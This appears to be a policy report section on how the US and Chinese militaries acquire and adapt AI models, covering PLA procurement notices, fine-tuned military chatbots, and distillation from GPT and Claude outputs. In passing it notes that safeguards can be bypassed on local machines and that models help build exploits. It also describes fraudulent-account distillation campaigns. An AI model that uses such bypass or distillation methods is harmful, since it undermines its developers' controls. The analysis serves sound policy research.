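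### Open and closed models at the Pentagon in 2026

Most American military staff who use a chatbot at work probably use a closed one. In December 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, launched the GenAI.mil platform with Google's Gemini. It is available to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Over 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the figure at almost 1.7 million in July.

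*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and a version of ChatGPT to the portal on 31 August. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic prevented this. All three models on the portal are approved for sensitive unclassified data, not classified data.

The user count is a poor measure of how much work the platform does. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The Pentagon had announced in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The official and the Pentagon may define "agent" differently, or access may vary between offices.

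The Pentagon has also begun to buy open models, but it has published much less about their use. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, among the eight. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, its family of open models. Michael described open source as "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not say when any of the models would be available.

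OpenAI's open models attracted military interest soon after their release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists an Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. In November 2025, CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* summarised a WIRED article reporting that the armed forces and their contractors saw the models as a way to get customisable AI that works offline. EdgeRunner AI's model is an early product of that interest.

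In June 2026 Amazon's cloud division received approval to offer gpt-oss and Nemotron for sensitive but unclassified Pentagon work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Closed GPT models received the same approval that day, so the Pentagon's security rules did not favour open or closed models for such work. Five days later, Edwards (2026) reported in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* on a Palantir product that lets American agencies run and control open models themselves.

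American forces can therefore get Nemotron, gpt-oss and versions of Llama 3 through approved suppliers in 2026. Which units use them, and for what, is not public. Nemotron has the strongest official backing because it has both a classified-network agreement and a cloud approval. The evidence of Llama use is older but more direct, since Tadross spoke of people who already had access. There is no published count of military users for any of the three models, whereas GenAI.mil has a published count of 1.7 million.

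### American and Chinese evidence compared

The published American work resembles ChatBIT more than the difference in publicity suggests. Both sides mostly built chatbots that answer questions about military subjects, and both started from free models trained by others.

| Tool | Task | Training data | Test | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Questions for intelligence staff | About 100,000 dialogues from the internet | Word overlap with reference answers | None |
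| AVIC jamming study | Planning radar jamming | Unclear; reports conflict | Reward score in a simulation | None |
| Defense Llama | Planning and intelligence questions | Doctrine, law and policy; amount unknown | A demonstration for one reporter | Company says military staff have access |
| TRACLM | Questions about the Army | 4,300 public Army documents | Multiple-choice questions with known answers | None for TRACLM; the same office used T0 |
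| EdgeRunner 20B | Questions from soldiers | 1.6 million question-answer pairs | Written answers, graded by another model | None in the paper |

The American tests are better than the Chinese ones. TRACLM's developers counted right and wrong answers, compared their model with others built on the same base model, and reported the scores where it did worse. EdgeRunner AI compared its model with a much stronger one than Vicuna. But in every case the people who built the tool also ran the test, and none of the tests measured whether soldiers or analysts did their jobs better. The evidence that fine-tuning an open model gives a military a large advantage is therefore weak in both countries.

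American teams have an advantage in training data because the US Army publishes so much of its doctrine. Staff at the Chinese academy behind ChatBIT had complained that they had too little suitable text to train on. But foreigners can use the American documents too. *SALUTE* (2026), from Korea University, built a training set, a test and a model from open-access American doctrine, government documents and ten years of defense news. South Korea is an ally, but a PLA laboratory could download the same manuals and train a model to answer as an American staff officer would, perhaps to play the enemy in an exercise.

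Evidence of use is better on the American side partly because Scale AI and Lockheed Martin want customers, so they announce that people use their tools. The ChatBIT researchers were writing for an academic journal and had no product to sell.

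## Chinese military purchases built around DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models

Since late 2024, PLA offices have asked for DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models by name in procurement notices, in which government bodies publish what they want to buy. These notices show which models military offices are prepared to pay for, in addition to what Chinese military researchers have tried in papers such as the one on ChatBIT.

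Two committees of the US House of Representatives described several of these notices in a report on 20 November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published it with a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Most of the report concerns American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that run Chinese open models. The chairmen want Washington to restrict those models, and the military records help their case. But the notices are the PLA's own documents, so readers can judge them separately from the chairmen's argument.

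### The five notices in the House report

*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, reviews the records. In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run GLM, the model family of the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network, where staff could adapt it for local use. Reuters reported on ChatBIT the following month, so at least one military office was already asking for a Chinese model while some military researchers were publishing experiments with Llama.

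In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" and required them to support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. The equipment was for the people who would build the system, so the buyer probably didn't have a working version yet.

The May notice was a request for comments, which buyers normally publish before they invite bids. It covered DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and MiniMax's models. All four model families had to work on an internal military network with no internet access, where staff would use them to write software and build AI agents.

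On 2 July the PLA asked for DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help produce medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. The buyer considered either model adequate. A civilian hospital might buy the same thing, and the military value is modest.

The 10 July notice was for a cyber range, a closed set of computers on which staff practise attacking and defending networks. The PLA specified DeepSeek and wanted it to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" (breaking into a system). A model that attacks practice computers can help people train to defend real ones or rehearse an attack, and the notice's wording fits both purposes.

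IANS gives no year for the May and July notices. The order of its account suggests 2026, as does the May notice's mention of Kimi, because Moonshot released its first large open-weight Kimi model in July 2025. The date matters most for the cyber range. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick at Georgetown, describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province that also wanted a cyber range with DeepSeek and used the same two phrases. The two notices may belong to one project that still lacked equipment more than a year later, or two units may have copied the same stock wording.

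According to IANS, the committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

### The visits to Zhipu

According to an annex to the House report, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals interception, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a channel to Zhipu.

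In American intelligence reports, moderate confidence usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks enough corroboration for a firmer judgement. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have been buying technical support for GLM, which the PLA had wanted since 2024, or arranging a closer relationship. The report also has a classified annex, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the chairmen drew on classified briefings, so they may have evidence that outsiders cannot check.

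The channel, if it exists, would be better evidence about Zhipu than any of the notices, because the PLA can run a developer's published weights without contacting it. The PLA would need contact to get a model before release, a version without safety training, or help from the engineers who built the model. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it.

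Neither Zhipu nor the Chinese government appears to have replied publicly to the report's military claims. When lawmakers wrote to DoorDash in the summer as part of the same inquiry, Chinese experts called their actions largely political, according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In September, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), also in Global Times, reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations". Mao was responding to a separate charge that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

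### From a request to a working system

After a request for comments, the buyer must still invite bids, sign a contract and take delivery, and soldiers must then find the tool useful. Contract awards are therefore better evidence of military use than requests. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1.

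*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025), again for the Jamestown Foundation, is the best collection of evidence on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents on a PLA procurement site from the previous six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers with Huawei chips. Its defense contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, were all for AI hardware, so they are stronger evidence that the PLA is buying machines to run AI than that anyone in the PLA relies on DeepSeek.

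Dozens of DeepSeek documents are also a small share of the notices on the site. Cheung and Lau say it carries around 25,000 a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek documents would be one in 45,000. Purchases that the PLA keeps secret don't appear on the site, and those could be the important ones.

Reuters saw the Jamestown study early and ran its own search. It found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to the version of its report printed by the Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek and China's defence ministry did not reply to Reuters' questions. Three months later, the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the US commerce secretary that PLA bodies had "reportedly" begun to deploy DeepSeek. The letter relied on the Jamestown study, so it adds no new evidence of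 deployment.

McFaul and Bresnick have looked at the most material, thousands of AI procurement documents from three years. They give some of the most military examples:

- In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, answering questions, writing documents, comparing images and analysing flight paths.
- Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles.
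- A third request was for DeepSeek to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The article concludes that the PLA "is deploying those models", a stronger claim than these procurement requests can support. Elsewhere, it says that the PLA is experimenting and that procurement documents don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. Those statements fit the evidence better.

A little evidence comes from people who use or supply the tools. Cheung and Lau cite a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters and said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek. This is comparable to Lockheed Martin staff using Llama, and isn't evidence of use by troops. Haver judged in June 2025 that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, which on the American intelligence scale means a probability of 55 to 80%. Haver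 based this on a Chinese defense contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. The contractor had a product to sell, but inventing a military customer would have carried some risk.

The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, released in December 2025, added little on actual use. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* quotes its finding that Chinese progress in 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models. The Pentagon thought such models useful for writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. It wrote that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put private companies' advances into military systems. That judgement concerns the PLA's access to the models, which was hardly in doubt once the weights were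 public.

#### Doubts inside the PLA

Some Chinese military experts have doubts about these models. Cheung and Lau describe evaluations in which defense institutes found unstable response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy consider R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles. They prefer DeepSeek's V3, which Cheung and Lau call more compact, but worry that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

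The point about size is wrong. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and both have 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Neither will fit in a small drone, which would need a much smaller model. The experts may have been thinking of speed, since V3 answers sooner than R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning first.

### A small model for reading military news

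*A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, a recent Chinese paper, describes fine-tuning a small model to pick out the people, organisations, weapons, dates and places in a news report, which is the first step in processing it. PLA intelligence staff do this task, though a military subject doesn't by itself make the paper a PLA project. In one training example, a news item reports that the American aircraft carrier Truman is in a Greek port for emergency repairs after hitting a merchant ship. The model has to list the US Navy, the carrier (number: one; condition: emergency repairs), the date and the port.

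The researchers fine-tuned small versions of Qwen and DeepSeek on 10,426 labelled texts. They also gave the models a database to search, with fields for the coordinates of fixed targets and the units stationed there, and for ships' hull numbers and home ports. An analyst could use the models and database together to track where American forces are and what state they are in.

They tested it on 1,000 other texts. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct entries that the model finds. F1 combines them:

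F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the full system this is 2 × 95.8 × 73.5 / (95.8 + 73.5) = 83.2. The older programs in the table were also built to extract information from text.

| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model with database | 95.8 | 73.5 | 83.2 |
| The same without fine-tuning | 79.6 | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| The same without the database | 91.2 | 54.8 | 68.5 |
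| BERT-CRF (older program) | 75.2 | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| UIE (older program) | 70.4 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| BiLSTM-CRF (older program) | 55.7 | 53.2 | 54.5 |

The new system finds about as much as UIE but makes far fewer false entries. If the texts contain 1,000 items to find, UIE finds 738 and adds about 310 wrong ones, while the new system finds 735 and adds about 32. That would save an analyst a lot of checking, but both systems miss about a quarter of the items. The new system also finds only 42.8% of the people in the texts, against 93.7% for UIE.

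The test is better than ChatBIT's because each entry is either right or wrong, and because the researchers removed one part of the system at a time to see what it contributed. Removing the database lowered F1 by 14.7 points, and removing the fine-tuning lowered it by 9.7. Without fine-tuning, the language model did no better than BERT-CRF.

The researchers left open whether anyone needs the small model, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek with 7 billion weights. They compared it with the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek on only one report, apparently invented, about American special forces in Iraq. The full model, which had no military training, identified both American organisations and counted the helicopters and tanks correctly. The small model missed both organisations. One example proves little, but an office with a large enough server might do just as well with the full model as downloaded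 and a good prompt, while the small model makes sense for an office with only one graphics card.

### How good the Chinese models are

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from one of the families in the PLA notices. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had released it on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed American model from about six months earlier (December 2025). In cyber tasks it was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed American model from about four months earlier (February 2026).

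Being a few months behind the best American models matters little for medical records or office documents, but it could matter in cyber operations, where the defender may have the newer model. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Even if they didn't, the PLA could bypass the safeguards on its own machines, so refusals would not hinder the model's use in a cyber range.

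Zhipu has since released a stronger model. According to the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, an unnamed American AI developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the foreword adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, considers Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open model so far.

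The foreword also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Nothing there links the attacker to the PLA, but the case makes the cyber range notices look realistic. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, had concluded in June that Chinese models can contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It argues that Americans should pay attention to what these models can do as well as how far behind they are.

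None of these tests used military questions. They show that the PLA can download a strong general model for free. Whether it can turn one into a good tool for a headquarters depends on its data, its engineers and its willingness to test honestly.

### How much Llama added

Meta responded to the ChatBIT report by saying that an old Llama model hardly mattered to China. This is the substitution argument, that a released model helps the PLA only as far as it is better than the best model the PLA could otherwise have had. How much better it is, if at all, depends heavily on the year.

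The evidence in 2026 favours Meta's position, because the PLA has GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, all of which work in Chinese. Losing access to Llama would not disrupt the plans of the buyers in the House report, since none of them asked for it. However, the committees were investigating Chinese models, so they may not have looked for notices that named American ones. A new American open model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, would help the PLA only for tasks where it outperforms the best Chinese model.

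McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA procurement notices require domestic technology, which gives Chinese buyers another reason to avoid American models. A laboratory can experiment with any model, but a supplier that offers a command system built on an American one may not qualify.

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, and for several months no Chinese company released an open-weight model of similar size and quality. Zhipu and Tsinghua University published ChatGLM-6B in March, but it had less than half as many parameters as the Llama model behind ChatBIT. By August, Baichuan and Alibaba had released models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that handled both Chinese and English. Llama therefore had a head start of perhaps half a year as a base for Chinese chatbots.

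The known military experiments mostly fell outside that period. The ChatBIT, NORINCO and AVIC papers all appeared between June and October 2024. The researchers probably stayed with Llama because they had started early, because most of the published methods and free software were written for it, or because they wanted to read English sources, which it handled well. These conveniences were real, but none of the three projects led to a tool that anyone is known to use, so the direct military benefit of the head start looks small.

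Llama contributed more indirectly, by helping Chinese companies build the substitutes. The start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for its Yi model in 2023, though it trained the weights itself. DeepSeek's first general language model largely followed the same design, and Alibaba's engineers credited Llama's approach in their report on the first Qwen. They could have learned most of this from Meta's published paper without having the weights. Still, their borrowing from Llama suggests that without Meta's work, China would probably have had equally good models somewhat later.

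Some models released under Chinese names also contain Llama's weights. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, made by training existing open models on R1's answers. Four were based on Qwen, and the other two, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were based on Llama. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA research laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. DeepSeek has no other 70-billion-parameter model, so the laboratory almost certainly planned to use a descendant of Llama 3.3, which Meta had released five months before the request.

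The laboratory could have managed without the Llama-based version of DeepSeek's R1. Its order also included Qwen-32B, and DeepSeek offered a version of R1 based on a Qwen model of that size that was nearly as good. At two bytes per weight, the two models on the order need about 204 gigabytes, which three H100 chips can hold, so the order left plenty of room for fine-tuning or many simultaneous runs. The chips, whose export to China the US government restricts, would have been the hardest American part to replace.

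The substitution argument works for Llama because Chinese companies now make good models, but it covers less than it seems to. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek and others trained their models on American-designed chips, and by 2025 those models were close to the best anywhere. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls DeepSeek's R1 "near-frontier". China's supply of models doesn't depend on Meta's decisions about Llama, but it still depends a good deal on American hardware.

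A foreign model may still have some value for intelligence analysis. Haver warns that analysts who rely on models trained to conform with Communist Party ideology could get less objective analysis. An American open model would be less likely to have that bias when summarising a report on Taiwan or the Party. PLA engineers could try to remove the bias from a Chinese model by fine-tuning, if their superiors wanted them to.

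## Chinese military training on the outputs of closed American models

Unlike Meta with Llama, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT and Claude private, and neither company offers its service in China. But Chinese researchers, some of them in the PLA, have reported training small models on text that GPT or Claude wrote. Two reviews of this work appeared in July 2026: a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, and Cheung (2026), *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. The studies they describe help show whether Meta could have kept the technology from the PLA by keeping Llama closed.

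### How distillation works

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A team sends the teacher questions or documents relevant to its task and stores the answers. It throws out the bad ones, then fine-tunes the student on the rest, just as it would on examples written by people. After that the team no longer needs the teacher, and the student can run on an isolated network.

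During training, the software checks what probability the student gave to each word that the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher described a piece of code with the words "returns the price", and the student gave those three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The student's error, called the loss, is

−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303 = 3.219

Most of the loss comes from "price", so the software mainly adjusts the student's weights to make that word more likely. The calculation doesn't use the teacher's weights. The student can learn only what appears in the teacher's answers, which cover only the subjects the team asked about.

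Most distillation is ordinary business, as Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained to American senators in April. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models, and academics regularly distil commercial models for research (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Vicuna, the chatbot that ChatBIT beat, was also made by distillation, using ChatGPT conversations as training data. AI companies mostly tolerate distillation unless someone uses the outputs to build a competing product, which their terms forbid.

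### Unit 96941 and GPT-3.5

The clearest military example is *基于大模型知识蒸馏的代码摘要自动生成* ("Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation"), which You, Liu and colleagues published in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* in 2025. All six authors belong to PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing.

A code summary describes in one sentence what a piece of a program does, which helps programmers maintain software that someone else wrote. ChatGPT writes good summaries, but using it means sending the code to an outside company, which You et al. note many organisations can't accept. You et al. therefore used GPT-3.5's summaries to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters, which they describe as comparable to GPT-3.5 at this one task.

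News coverage described the student model as a domestic model for use inside military networks. The abstract mentions neither a Chinese model nor military code, though a PLA unit worried about sending code to outsiders presumably has military code in mind. The abstract also omits scores and the number of examples.

#### The Notre Dame study

An American study does give such numbers, and the Chinese abstract follows the American one almost sentence by sentence. *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), written two years earlier at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, addressed the same problem with the same teacher and a student of the same size. The PLA article's main finding, as quoted by Cheung, was that student and teacher showed no significant differences in accuracy, completeness or concision, and Su and McMillan had found the same.

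Su and McMillan took about 2.15 million Java methods, short blocks of code that each do one job, from open-source projects. In June 2023 they used the same short request to get a one-sentence description of each from GPT-3.5, and discarded some 20,000 answers that were empty or not in English. This was probably cheap, because OpenAI's price fell that month to $1.50 per million tokens sent and $2 per million received. At those prices, the whole collection would have cost around $600 if the average method took 150 tokens and the average summary 25.

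They then trained student models of different sizes on different amounts of this material. The students included Jam, a small model that Su and others had already trained on 52 million Java methods, and StarCoder, a much larger open model for code.

| Student | Parameters | GPT-3.5 summaries used | METEOR | USE | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam, small | 38 million | 2.15 million | 32.11 | 60.43 | 2 |
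| Jam, medium | 110 million | 2.15 million | 37.18 | 64.82 | 4 |
| Jam, large | 350 million | 170,000 | 40.73 | 68.21 | 1 |
| Jam, large | 350 million | 2.15 million | 44.77 | 70.85 | 10.5 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 170,000 | 44.80 | 71.55 | 28 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1.25 million | 46.38 | 72.74 | 195 |

METEOR measures how well the words of two summaries match and gives credit for similar words. USE turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close the two lists are. Both scores compare the student model's summaries with GPT-3.5's, so they measure how well the student imitates GPT-3.5, including any mistakes it made.

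With 2.15 million examples, the large Jam did about as well as StarCoder with 170,000, although StarCoder has 44 times as many parameters. A team with little hardware could make up for a small model by asking GPT-3.5 more questions. The large Jam's weights take up 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Su and McMillan trained it overnight on a workstation.

They also had 15 people with computing degrees judge 450 pairs of summaries. On a four-point scale for accuracy, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.11 and Jam 3.05. The judges preferred GPT-3.5's summary overall 52% of the time and Jam's 46%. When five other people judged 150 of the same pairs, GPT-3.5 led by 56% to 43%. Jam's summaries were therefore close in quality to its teacher's, and probably a little worse.

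GPT-3.5's code summaries were valuable as training material. In another comparison, the judges preferred them to the programmers' own comments 80% of the time. Su and McMillan then trained one student model on 170,000 of the human comments and another on GPT-3.5's summaries of the same code. Judges preferred the second model's summaries by 71% to 24%. A PLA unit with plenty of human-written comments would still have had a reason to want OpenAI's output.

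#### What the resemblance leaves open

The US National Science Foundation partly funded the work of Su and McMillan, who put their models and the GPT-3.5 summaries online. Anyone could download the summaries and use them to train a student model without an OpenAI account.

Unit 96941 may have repeated the experiment with summaries it collected itself, reused the Notre Dame data, or mainly presented the Notre Dame work to Chinese readers. If it collected its own summaries, someone queried GPT-3.5 a very large number of times for a foreign military. OpenAI would have had little reason for alarm if the unit sent only public code, as Su and McMillan did. The unit would use the student model on military code later, on its own machines. If the unit reused the Notre Dame data, it would not have needed an OpenAI account that the company could block.

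It is also uncertain whom the tool was for. The article itself gives only the unit's number and city. Cheung writes that the unit may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and that all unit numbers beginning with 96 are assigned to that force. Reuters describes the unit differently. Whichever branch it belongs to, one-sentence summaries of Java code are a convenience for programmers, and nobody has reported that the unit's programmers use the tool.

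### Training data from Claude and InstructGPT

Another Chinese study used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model that Anthropic released in March 2024, to make training data for a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The researchers proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. This appears to be the work that Cheung attributes to North University of China, which grew out of the arms industry.

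A classifier needs labelled examples, which are slow to write by hand. A team with fifty examples of a category can ask a chatbot for five hundred more and train a small classifier on all of them. Toner describes producing this kind of synthetic training data as one of the most common uses of distillation today. The study shows that Claude's output reached a university with defense ties, but it is weak evidence about the PLA because the proposed users are more likely to be censors or police than soldiers.

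The third case is *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏*, a 2024 article by Li, Pu and colleagues on distilling step-by-step reasoning. The researchers come from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force separate from the PLA. To teach a small model to work through problems, they fine-tuned it on a large model's answers and written-out reasoning. According to Cheung, the large model was OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022. The team collected eight responses to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that the small model had greatly improved.

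This kind of distillation could matter more than distilling code summaries, because a student model that learned to reason might handle questions nobody had asked the teacher model. But Li and colleagues write about common sense and mathematical logic, and their abstract describes no police or military task.

### What the two reviews counted

Reuters' figure of more than 80 papers and patents includes studies of computer vision for drones, so it is not a count of military models trained on ChatGPT or Claude. In computer vision, "distillation" usually means training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible label. Google researchers introduced the technique under that name in 2015, for image and speech recognition. If a large model gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a tank, 20% a truck and 10% a bus, the small model learns to reproduce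 all three numbers, and so also learns that this tank looks rather like a truck.

A team normally runs the large model itself to get such numbers for every photograph, so the teacher is usually the team's own model or one it has downloaded. The resulting model may have more military value than a chatbot, since a drone that can recognise vehicles with its own small computer doesn't need a radio link to a server. But OpenAI and Anthropic could not have prevented this kind of training by guarding their language models more closely.

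Jamestown's set is smaller. Cheung reviewed "dozens" of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and cites about 15. By Cheung's descriptions, only four of those clearly involved training a model on the outputs of a closed American one: the studies by Unit 96941, by Xidian with the Armed Police, by North University of China, and by Guizhou Minzu University, a civilian institution. The Guizhou Minzu study used GPT-3.5 and kept only answers that agreed with one another. PLA staff wrote one of the four. The other papers include surveys, a legal article and studies of attacks on AI models, some of which use distillation as a tool.

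For policing and surveillance, Cheung finds that most of the teacher models appear to be Chinese. Engineers at the state-owned electronics group CETC, for example, shrank large security models to run inside street cameras. Cheung also writes that another CETC institute has built tools for intelligence collection and for tracing cyberattacks, but the paper cited in the notes is a survey of how people use language models in that field, so it is poor evidence that the institute built the tools.

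Several of Cheung's notes don't match the text. For the Claude classifier, Cheung cites an article about attacks on image-reading models in military command systems. The likelier source is a 2025 article by Yin Zhaoyu, Song Wen'ai and Liu Honghao on classifying text with few examples and limited hardware, which Cheung cites for a claim about watermarks. Cheung cites a third article, which is about watermarks, where the one on command systems belongs. The three references seem to have been mixed up, so the studies probably exist as described.

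Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between a Chinese experiment and its publication, so these papers mostly concern American models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung reasonably concludes that they show the least the PLA can do now. Because of the delay, the published cases also can't show whether the PLA is distilling the much stronger models of 2026.

### American outputs inside Chinese models

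The PLA may also benefit from American models indirectly, by using Chinese models trained on American outputs. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises what the American companies disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. It targeted Claude's ability to write software and use other programs. Moonshot did so in part, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning. OpenAI reported similar conduct by DeepSeek employees, and Google reported that Gemini had been targeted too.

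PLA buyers have asked for models from all three Chinese companies. If Anthropic is right, some of Claude's outputs helped train models that military offices want to run, even without soldiers using Claude themselves. How much the outputs helped is uncertain. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason they keep up, and warns against assuming that Chinese progress depends on theft. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the companies, also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit.

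Researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences found other signs of borrowing, as Cheung recounts. In their tests, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest deliberate copying but don't prove it, because the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and a developer who collects web pages will pick some of it up.

Anthropic has responded by banning accounts, tightening its checks on new customers and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material. Beijing rejects the charge, but not every Chinese expert denies the practice. Cheung cites Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, who considers the American companies' bans on distillation practically unenforceable. Han wants Beijing to let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

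### What closed access prevents

Because OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 closed, the PLA's Unit 96941 could not run it on its own network, fine-tune it on secret documents or switch it from code to intelligence reports. ChatBIT's makers could do all of these things with Llama. The student model in the Notre Dame study can describe Java methods but is of little use for anything else. Su and McMillan cite earlier research which found that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT in general, rather than on one task, do badly on requests unlike their training examples. A military that wanted ten skills would need suitable questions for each, and a way to check the answers.

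Distillation also requires a student model that already has some ability. Jam had learned Java from 52 million methods before it was trained on GPT-3.5's summaries. More demanding skills require a stronger student, which for most teams means an open-weight model, so closed American models are easiest to copy from when good open models are available. China now produces its own open models, so American companies could no longer prevent distillation by keeping all their weights private.

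OpenAI can also cut off a customer, and the team has to return with new questions because a student model does not improve when its teacher does. However, Toner notes that many measures that would stop distillation would also flag legitimate customers. Stricter checks also cannot recall answers that a customer, such as Notre Dame, has already published.

A stolen model would be far more useful to the PLA than a distilled one, because it would have all the original's capabilities and the PLA could adapt it freely. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to steal. Thieves have so far taken other material. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology, and in April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training material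 to the leading American laboratories. Toner expects that much of the Mercor data could be used to train advanced models, and using it would not require querying GPT or Claude.

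## Legal rules meant to keep civilian models out of military use

OpenAI chose to keep GPT-3.5 closed. Developers can also write restrictions into a licence, and governments can restrict models, chips or purchases by law. These rules apply at different points between the sale of a chip and the use of a finished tool.

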